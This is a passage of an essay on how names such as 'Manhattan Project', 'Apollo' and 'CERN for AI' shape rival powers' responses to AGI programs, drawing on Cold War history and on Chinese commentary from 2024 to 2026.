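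The United States was far enough ahead in the technology to build the system alone, but it chose to share it to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Imposing an American network on everyone would have undermined that goal. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decisions, however, it also needed 12.5% from other members, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40%.

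Forethought concludes from this that a powerful country can set up a project quickly with a few allies, keep most of the control, and promise to renegotiate later. Intelsat was not neutral, though. The Americans left the United Nations out of the negotiations partly because they feared the Soviet Union would delay them. The Soviets set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. They could be relaxed about Intelsat because a telephone satellite didn't threaten their nuclear weapons. Forethought accepts that AGI would matter much more to armies than satellites did, and suggests limiting full access to a small group of founders.

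In the 2026 draft of an "Intelsat for AGI", the founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and countries that trained them without permission would be cut off from trade in AI. Founders could also shut down the project's data centers with remote kill switches, so that the United States couldn't simply take them over.

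Under the draft, China could join, but not as a founder. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass anything they agreed on. China could buy shares but could never block a decision, and it would have no kill switch. Forethought writes openly that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controlled. The note is tentative, and its aim of giving developers time to slow down for safety is reasonable. But the plan is a monopoly strategy in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and naming it after a cooperative body wouldn't hide that from China.

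Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively suggests that a single project would be worse than several, because it would put too much power in too few hands.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on ordinary company law instead of a new organization. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rival governments. Any one country might own up to 20%, and the host government would still set safety rules. Bostrom points out that a nationalized American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He hopes that wealthy and powerful people in rival countries who owned shares would have a reason to protect the project rather than sabotage it.

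Investors would worry that Washington might seize a successful company, so Bostrom lists ways to reassure them. They range from almost free to very expensive:

1. Officials or company leaders could make informal pledges to respect shareholders' rights.
2. Governments could write the protections into laws and treaties.
3. The company could keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad, where Washington couldn't easily take them.
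4. A group of countries could each hold a secret key, and the data centers would stop if too few of them sent regular approval.

The pledge would reassure other countries little more than a name does. Sharing the keys is stronger evidence of the government's intentions, because a government planning to take the company for itself would be giving other countries the means to stop it. A rival that held one of the keys would have some power over the program and wouldn't need to trust what the Americans said about it.

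Bostrom claims that shares might make China's own program less urgent, not that they would persuade China to give it up. His model could still alarm a rival. In the version with a single company, the American government would help that company get a large lead, perhaps by restricting competitors' access to chips, and could also block sales of the company's best systems abroad. A Chinese investment fund might make a great deal of money from the company even as China lost its nuclear deterrent. Bostrom thinks a CERN for AGI might be more acceptable to the great powers, but harder to protect from spies and slower to set up.

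Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development, is a friendlier domestic model. A Washington Examiner article proposes it for AI and describes a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They doubted that the government could run a large project itself, since companies lead the field and employ most of the talent, but they saw a clear need for it to help protect companies from foreign spies. Under the article's plan, the government would set goals and tests, fund some research, coordinate computing power, provide security and work with allies.

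The article's goal is an AI system that could do ten years' worth of AI research in one year, and according to the article, the country could certainly get there within a year with the right coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same figure, a decade of progress in a year, to describe AI that improves itself without human researchers. They consider it one of the most likely routes to a strategic monopoly, and therefore one of the most likely reasons for an attack. Few names are less threatening than that of a vaccine program, but the Warp Speed plan has a more alarming goal than the Apollo program that Chessen and Martell propose, and it has no role for China.

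## How rival powers responded to the original projects

The Soviet Union treated the Manhattan Project and Apollo as a rival's projects and set up its own counterpart to CERN, so its responses offer some evidence on whether a project's name changes what a rival does. The Manhattan Project is an odd test case because its name was a disguise. The Army called the organization the Manhattan Engineer District, after the location of its first offices, to avoid drawing attention to its purpose. Soviet leaders learned about the bomb from newspapers, spies and finally the destruction of Hiroshima.

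### What Moscow knew about the bomb

Early Soviet work on uranium owed a lot to a newspaper article. On 5 May 1940 The New York Times reported on its front page that physicists at Columbia University were experimenting with uranium-235, and that German scientists had orders to work on nothing else. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed the article to his father, a famous mineralogist in the Soviet Union. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, his father wrote to the Academy of Sciences and then to the government, and by the end of July the academy had a commission on uranium. That October two young physicists in Kharkiv proposed a bomb that could destroy London or Berlin, but experts in Moscow rejected the idea as unrealistic.

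American secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the Red Army, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("In 1913 the Russian Physicist Georgy Flerov Was Born").

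Soviet spies already had much better information. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. A month later Moscow received the British scientific report behind that decision. The report concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that the work would take two or three years.

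The Soviet government did nothing with the report. Holloway gives two reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). German armies were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years couldn't stop them. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, also thought the material from his British spies was too good and suspected a trap.

Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after hearing about German work on a bomb. Its leader, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, doubted that it could help win the war. He read the British report that autumn and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Even so, Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Holloway estimates that it had about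 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, less than 1% of the American project's peak workforce.

By then Soviet intelligence was excellent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a metal core until it detonates. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) gave Beria the weight of the core, the thickness of its casing and the amount of bomb material the Americans had. It predicted a test on 10 July with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place six days later and was three or four times as powerful.

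Stalin knew that the Americans were close to having an extraordinary weapon, but he still didn't treat his own bomb as urgent. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a rival will act as soon as it detects a dangerous program. The obvious explanation is that he had a war to win and the Americans were his allies. But he may also not have grasped how much the bomb would matter until the Americans used one.

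### What Hiroshima changed

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin in passing that the United States had a powerful new weapon. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, later explained that they had kept the remark casual because a fuller account might have brought the Soviet Union into the war against Japan sooner. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying that he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan, the British foreign secretary heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter said that he just nodded. Three Soviet officials recalled him saying that the Soviets would have to speed up their own project, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace.

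In Holloway's view, the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 still shocked Stalin. He brought forward his attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. On 20 August he created a Special Committee under Beria to build a bomb. His order, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), available in translation from the Wilson Center, told Beria to collect more intelligence on atomic bombs abroad. It also forbade anyone to interfere with the work or ask about it without permission, which gave the Soviet project the same freedom from outside scrutiny as the Manhattan Project.

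In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and left much of the country in ruins. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Kurchatov's team tested its first bomb in August 1949, using the American plutonium design because that was the quickest way to build one. The speed astonished Americans, although the test came later than the 1947 date Kurchatov had promised.

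Holloway thinks Stalin didn't expect a war for another twenty or thirty years but worried that the Americans would use their monopoly on the atomic bomb to pressure him. He wanted a bomb of his own and, until he had one, a reputation for not being afraid of theirs. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs frightened people with weak nerves. He had also seen how the Americans behaved, because Soviet intelligence found out that American forces had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from part of eastern Germany before Soviet troops took it over.

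Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in Stalin's position to sabotage its rival's program. Soviet spies inside the American laboratories seem only to have copied the work. The two governments were allies at first, and damaging the project would have deprived Stalin of his best source of information. Copying was also enough, since the Soviet Union could survive four years of American nuclear monopoly. A state that expected to lose everything within weeks of a rival's success would have less reason to settle for copying.

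The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb in advance and propose managing it together. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his book, but by the end he thought Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway and might have heard a frank announcement as a threat. He still believes Truman should have made one, because it might have left less bitterness.

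### A race against a program that had stopped

For most of the war, the Americans' fear of Germany rested on guesswork. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs "on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German effort, as Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data. Compton assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own colleagues and had started earlier. This was a reasonable assumption, and it helped him get more resources for his laboratory.

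Germany had made a similar mistake. Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, wrote after the war that his government took up the research because of news in 1939 that the American military was paying for it. Plokhy points out that the American government had not yet funded a bomb. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided a bomb would take too much effort. Heisenberg asked the armaments minister for so little money that the minister concluded he wasn't serious. According to Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), when captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg at first suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the Americans.

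Word that the German effort had stalled reached the Americans gradually, and it had very little effect on their work:

- By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was going nowhere. Heisenberg was too easy to find, and nobody was building factories.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this while any "definite possibilities" remained that it was wrong.
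- In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that they were probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, searched documents and laboratories in Strasbourg and found that Germany had no bomb.

Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called the Strasbourg evidence "irrefutable", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Wellerstein writes that Goudsmit was less sure at the time and wanted further checks, and Groves doubted the evidence until his men had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. Groves faced a real problem, because failing to find a secret program doesn't prove that none exists. But his standard of proof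 would have kept the project running whatever Germany was doing, much like Kuiken's advice about China.

The Americans believed they were in a race, which made some gambles look sensible. They backed two bomb fuels at once and tried several ways of separating uranium. Ord calculates that they spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the war as in the three before. They also accepted the risk that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller and other physicists had worried about this, and although their calculations showed that it was extremely unlikely, some of them were still uneasy on the day of the test. Because the project was secret, very few people were involved in the decision to accept that risk.

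*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, makes the strongest accusation, that scientists who thought they were racing Hitler brought nuclear weapons into the world perhaps ten years early. It argues that the United States would hardly have spent so much in peacetime, and that if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have agreed on controls. Nobody can check this, but Britain had decided to build a bomb before the Americans committed themselves, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built one without espionage, only more slowly. The accusation is unfair to the scientists of 1942, when the United States and Germany were at about the same stage, but it has more force against those who kept going in late 1944.

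Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. But he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news from Alsos. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

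Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. So the one person who thought the evidence should end the project couldn't discuss it with those who might have agreed. He got some idea of why his colleagues stayed from conversations before and after he left. Many were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

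Groves's remark also matters for what rivals should believe. The official purpose was to deter Germany, but Groves, who ran the project, was already thinking about the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders had heard both the official purpose and what Groves said at dinner, they would have been wise to believe Groves.

### Apollo and the hidden Soviet program

Kennedy publicly announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but for more than three years the Soviet government approved no plan to match it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had won a series of victories in space at little expense by using a rocket designed as a missile. A landing would need a much larger rocket with no obvious military use. In October 1963 he said that his country wasn't planning to send cosmonauts to the Moon, which was roughly true. Kennedy replied that he wouldn't bet on Soviet intentions and that the United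 States should continue.

In August 1964 a secret Soviet decree ordered a Moon landing later in the decade. The program started late and never had enough money, and its two main designers, Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei, spent much of their energy competing with each other. Korolev's giant N1 rocket flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. The second rocket fell back onto its launch pad and wrecked it 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. Afterwards Soviet officials let people think they had never been racing to the Moon, and didn't admit that they had been until 1989.

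American spy satellites had photographed the launch site of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, so the CIA knew about it although most Americans didn't. Reports that cosmonauts might soon fly around the Moon helped persuade NASA to send Apollo 8 there in December 1968, on the first Saturn V to carry a crew. The Soviet Union learned a lot about the American program because Apollo was so open, but it did not become more open about its own.

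Kennedy twice tried to turn the Moon race into a joint project with the Soviet Union. Khrushchev turned him down when they met in Vienna in June 1961. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. Two days earlier he had discussed the national security label for Apollo with NASA's James Webb, so in the same week he was considering presenting the program as more friendly to foreign audiences and as more military to Congress.

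The Soviet government never formally answered Kennedy's offer of a joint landing. In October the House of Representatives voted to stop NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country, and the final law required the consent of Congress for a joint landing with any country. On 12 November Kennedy ordered NASA to draw up proposals for cooperation anyway. He was assassinated ten days later, and the idea faded under Lyndon Johnson. Khrushchev's son Sergei said long afterwards that his father had been coming round to it. That might be true, but it rests on Sergei's memory, and Khrushchev never had to make the decision.

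Legislators had funded a race against the Soviets, and they objected when Kennedy tried to make the moon landing a joint effort. This is some of the best evidence that the way a project is framed can constrain a government. The race framing constrained Kennedy because it had already attracted money and supporters, and he couldn't undo that with a speech.

The contest for prestige does not seem to have lowered hostility or drawn it away from weapons. Between 1962 and the end of the decade the Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from a few dozen to more than 1,000, and it overtook the United States soon afterwards. The Moon program had to compete with the arms race for money. But little suggests that Apollo made the arms race worse, and historians more often attribute the Soviet buildup to the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis. In July 1969, as a small courtesy, Soviet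 scientists gave NASA the flight path of an uncrewed probe that was circling the Moon at the same time as Apollo 11, to show that the two wouldn't collide. An American crew and a Soviet crew docked in orbit in 1975, but by then relations had improved for other reasons.

### CERN, Dubna and the break with Russia

CERN's founders worried mostly that Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, which had the money and the machines. Seifert gives most of the credit for CERN to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had stopped working on fission in 1942 to keep out of the war effort. Amaldi turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him, and he campaigned for a shared European accelerator without military involvement. In December 1949 a French official read out a proposal by the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie for a laboratory belonging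 to several nations.

The proposal became a project with American help. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, proposed a resolution at UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture body, in favor of regional laboratories. Seifert thinks Washington supported him for strategic reasons, including a wish to bring in West Germany, which neither the French nor the Nordic planners had intended. He thinks it also wanted to steady Western Europe against communism and preferred Europeans to build accelerators rather than reactors that could lead to bombs. He guesses that CERN may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years.

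Seifert admits that he inferred much of this from about 20 hours of research, and jokingly calls it close to propaganda. The number of years and his suggestion that the Defense Department helped write the resolution are both guesses. His general point is easier to accept, since the Americans were rebuilding Western Europe as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Amaldi could sincerely want peaceful science while his American supporters wanted a stronger alliance. Of CERN's twelve founding members, only Yugoslavia was communist, and it had broken with Moscow in 1948.

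The Soviet bloc set up its own version of CERN in March 1956, when eleven communist countries, including China, East Germany and Poland, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. Its members shared the costs and the research, as CERN's did, but the Soviet Union paid almost half the budget. CERN probably encouraged the decision to open the site to allies and call it international. The laboratories weren't built in response to CERN, as the first accelerator at Dubna had been running since 1949 as part of the secret Soviet nuclear effort.

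So the rival bloc did respond to an open venture, but in a fairly harmless way. Physicists from the two institutes were soon visiting each other. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, and in return CERN's scientists could work there. This cooperation outlasted the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and Russian institutes later helped build the Large Hadron Collider. China, however, left Dubna in the 1960s after quarreling with Moscow.

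After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. The Council kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, despite objections from Ukrainians, who pointed out that the institute is in Russia and depends largely on Russian money.

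A government thinking of joining a CERN for AI could learn from Russia's experience at CERN that scientific cooperation can survive a great deal of political hostility, but that the other members can still shut a country out. Losing access to the world's most capable AI could leave a country seriously weaker than its rivals, while losing access to a particle collider sets back its physicists. China would therefore probably want much stronger guarantees than Russia had, or its own laboratory as insurance.

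### What three cases can show

The strength of the Soviet responses fits the view that rivals care most about what a program could do to them. The bomb could destroy Soviet cities, and Stalin responded within two weeks with everything his country could spare. The Moon landing threatened only Soviet prestige, and the response was late and underfunded. CERN threatened nobody, and the Soviet Union was soon working with it.

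But the cases also differ in many other ways. Stalin was reacting in 1945 to the recent destruction of Hiroshima, Khrushchev had other priorities, and the physicists at Dubna had friends at CERN. The projects also differed in secrecy, cost and purpose. Any of these differences could explain some of the pattern, and three cases are too few to separate their effects.

The names have also taken on new associations. "Manhattan" referred to an office address in 1942, but it now reminds people of Hiroshima. An official in Beijing who hears the name today knows how the first project ended, which nobody in Moscow could have known in 1942. The original projects can suggest how a rival might react to a secret weapon, a public contest or a shared laboratory, but they can't show how one would react to a new program with an old name.

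American presidents twice changed how they described a program without changing the program itself, and these cases are the nearest thing to a test of whether rivals respond to the words. At Potsdam, Truman tried to make the bomb sound unremarkable, but Stalin had his spies' reports and wasn't fooled. Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint expedition to the Moon while his engineers kept working on an American landing, and he got no formal reply. Soviet leaders don't seem to have acted on the words either time. Kennedy's offer might have done better if he had lived to back it with a budget and a plan, though it would then have been a different program.

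## How China has read the American names

In November 2024, the U.S.-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-like program to race to AGI. Chinese officials have since had to interpret an old name on a new program, which Soviet leaders never had to do. The responses published by Chinese officials, scholars and journalists are the most direct evidence on whether the names alarm China.

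These people differ greatly in authority. Foreign Ministry spokespeople speak for the government, scholars at state institutes probably stay within limits the government accepts, and bloggers speak only for themselves. Many of them also wrote in English for foreign readers and had reason to sound calm.

### "Manhattan" as a lesson in organization

Six weeks after the commission's report, Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, printed a reply by an expert at CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry. *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) is mild despite its accusing headline. The expert thinks Washington wants to keep its technological lead and profit from AGI, and expects more government money for American research. The article mentions in passing that the original project produced the first atomic bombs, but never suggests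 that the new plan would threaten China's security.

The expert then recommends that other nations see the plan as "a call to action" and that governments bring together people, materials and money for big problems, as the Manhattan Project did. People who fear an arms race worry about this response. But an expert at an industrial research institute would probably recommend more investment whatever Washington called its plan.

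Chinese leaders say that their system can concentrate strength to accomplish big things. Their favorite example is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The name covers both a secret weapon and a public triumph in space, so it combines the associations of Manhattan and Apollo. It also recalls a poor country catching up after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. A Chinese official who invoked it for AI would therefore be promising to overcome a blockade, whereas Americans use "Manhattan Project" to recall how the leader got there first. Chinese readers who are proud of their own bomb program may find the American name less sinister than Americans expect.

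Two Chinese researchers read the Stargate program in a similar way, although it has none of the three names. President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build huge data centers, in January 2025. Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and Lessons of the US 'Stargate Project' for China's AI Development"), concluded that it was meant to speed up AGI and secure American technological supremacy. They expected a tighter technology blockade and fiercer competition for markets and talent. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the project behind their paper, so they are closer to policymaking than a newspaper commentator. Like the CCID expert, they advise China to spend more on research and get companies and universities to work together. They saw Stargate as a bid for dominance even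 without the Manhattan name, though the commission's plan may have influenced their view.

### Readings of the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Chinese writers, who now had an official program to judge, disagreed about the comparison.

Li Yan's *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), written in English, rejected the Manhattan comparison within about two weeks of the mission's announcement. Li directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government think tank. Li argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of specific historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit competition in AI. The CCID expert had admired that same concentration a year earlier. Li's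 view is close to that of American critics such as Martin and Halina, and Li treats the name as a poor description rather than a threat.

Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai took the program more seriously. Their *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) gives the president's order "extraordinary strategic weight" and compares the mobilization to both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. It uses both names to mean a large state effort, without the contrast that Chessen and Martell draw between them. If other Chinese analysts use the names this way, switching from Manhattan to Apollo would do very little to reassure them.

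Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, does not mention the name in his essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. He describes Genesis as an order that applies the most advanced models to government research on energy, materials, climate and the life sciences. He groups it with orders on data centers and technology exports as part of an American strategy to stay ahead by building better models.

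Lu also writes that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, and that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. This is weak evidence against the commission's claim that China is racing toward AGI. Americans can learn little about Chinese laboratories from a word missing from official plans, just as Beijing can learn little about American ones from the name "Manhattan". A Chinese scholar also has reason to play down his country's ambitions.

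The most enthusiastic use of the Manhattan name came from Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site. Its *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) ("The United States Formally Launches the Genesis Mission") appeared on 6 August with a headline calling the program the Manhattan of the AI era. The author writes for an account on the messaging app WeChat, and Huxiu notes that the views are the author's own.

After that headline, the article is about laboratories. The author describes Genesis as an attempt to turn AI into scientific infrastructure, like telescopes and particle accelerators, and thinks whichever country finds new materials, energy sources and chips fastest will gain the next technological advantage. The author also questions whether nine-month funding rounds suit basic research and whether AI can produce a new theory as Newton and Einstein did. The article doesn't discuss weapons, although some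 of the program's laboratories design nuclear warheads. The author uses "Manhattan" mostly to mean something big and important, as many Americans do.

### Objections to the word "race"

Chinese scholars object much more to "race" than to "Manhattan". In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that "race" is "not merely rhetorical". The center has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. According to Xiao, people who believe they are racing put speed ahead of safety and stop sharing information. Politicians then can't cooperate without seeming to give something away, and each side starts to see the other's precautions as hostile. For example, a laboratory that tightened its security to keep out criminals might appear to be hiding a weapon.

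The mechanism is plausible, but Xiao doesn't describe a case in which the word itself changed a Chinese decision. Americans also use the idea of a race to justify limits on chip sales, so Chinese institutions have an interest in discrediting it.

Qi Haotian, who writes about military AI in the same Tsinghua collection, puts more weight on what the two armed forces do. He thinks each side fears falling behind, and that new deployments by one push the other to spend at least as much. American commanders have tried to signal restraint, and China has repeatedly said it doesn't want an arms race, but Qi observes that neither country is willing to look weak. In his view, years of reassurances have not slowed the military competition, as one would expect when they don't bind either country. His colleague Sun Chenghao is more hopeful about language and suggests that the two countries think of themselves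 as "co-risk bearers" instead of competitors.

The Chinese government takes the same line as these scholars in milder terms. On 5 June 2026 a reporter from state television asked about Western claims that AI had become a contest between China and the United States. Mao Ning, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). Questions from state television let the ministry make points it wants to make, so Beijing evidently thinks the word "contest" is worth opposing in public.

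Werner (2024), an American, made the case against race language before any of these Chinese writers. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner warns that AI companies talk about China to win support in Washington, but that Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that the loser will be dominated forever, they have strong reason to speed up, steal models or cut off the supply of chips. However, the Chinese measures Werner lists are responses to American export controls. They include limits on gallium and germanium exports, support for Chinese toolmakers and a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry. China would have needed these measures even if American executives had never mentioned a race.

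### The exchange over "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and Trump wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

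Reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the term on 26 September. A spokesperson answered that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respects its choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that countries could seek consensus as the technology continued to develop. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied what Trump had said about Xi.

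Beijing didn't adopt the term. Its own list of the summit's results, summarized in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, describes a bilateral dialogue on AI, the subject the two governments had agreed to discuss in May. On 10 or 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a new dialogue with China on SI", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence when he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

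Trump's renaming of AI as "superintelligence" is the closest thing to an experiment on names, because the word changed while the programs, budgets and laws stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage efforts to build superintelligence in the strict sense, so if an alarming word were enough to frighten Beijing, this one should have. But Trump had said he was only renaming AI, so Chinese officials learned nothing about American plans from the new term. They also had reason to be polite during a state visit, and naming a technology is less provocative than naming a program to develop it first.

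The two countries' different terms could still cause misunderstanding. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", while Xinhua reported Xi's wish to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both statements. Bessent's statement covers drones that exist today if "SI" means AI in general, but no existing weapon if it means superintelligence. Tsinghua and Brookings have published three reports on AI terms to prevent such misunderstandings, and a written agreement would have to define whichever term it used.

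### Apollo, CERN and China's own proposals

The United States has never had two AI programs that differed only in name, one called a Manhattan Project and the other an Apollo or a CERN. Comparing China's responses to such a pair would be a good test of the friendlier names. Washington has also never officially offered China a place in a CERN for AI, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one.

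China has been proposing its own international arrangements for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai, and his government published an action plan for governing AI worldwide. A year later China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). These offers mainly concern rules and access to the technology, and don't involve pooling the most advanced research in one laboratory.

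Xiao writes that "sweeping cooperation frameworks may be unrealistic" and that China and the United States should start with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to warn each other about accidents, citing the Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as precedents. A CERN for AI led by the United States would therefore have to overcome Chinese doubts about trust and compete with an organization that China helped found, and its name would not help it do either.

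### Names compared with actions

Official Chinese responses from 2026 show what Beijing chooses to protest. The March remarks are in the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the April remarks are in China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), and the November threat is in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

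| Date in 2026 | What prompted the response | What Chinese officials said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to probe China's power grids and networks | The United States is the main source of instability in cyberspace | China's Foreign Ministry |
| April | American accusations that China had stolen AI laboratories' intellectual property | The claims are "utterly groundless" and Washington should stop its "technological coercion" | China Daily |
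| June | Western talk of an AI race | Rivalry should not dominate AI | China's Foreign Ministry |
| September | The new name "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice | Xinhua |
| November | New American limits on remote access to advanced chips | Two ministries objected, and one threatened countermeasures | Global Times and The Straits Times |

Beijing responded most angrily to chip limits, reported cyber plans and accusations of theft. Its response to the accusations shows that it reacts to words as well as actions when the words attack China directly or might justify sanctions, but the name "Manhattan Project" does neither on its own.

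Chinese scholars list much the same complaints. Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, traces American pressure from the trade blacklisting of Huawei, through the Biden administration's strict controls on selected technologies, to a possible ban on Chinese AI models. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, characterize American policy by its sanctions, alliances and focus on national security. What a program is called is not central to either discussion.

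Beijing may protest more about chip rules than about American names because governments protest about things they hope to change, and it can bargain over rules much more easily than over a word. Its protests may therefore be a better guide to what it wants from Washington than to what it fears. A name like "race" or "Manhattan" could also hurt China even if its leaders ignore it, by helping American officials win support for new export controls.

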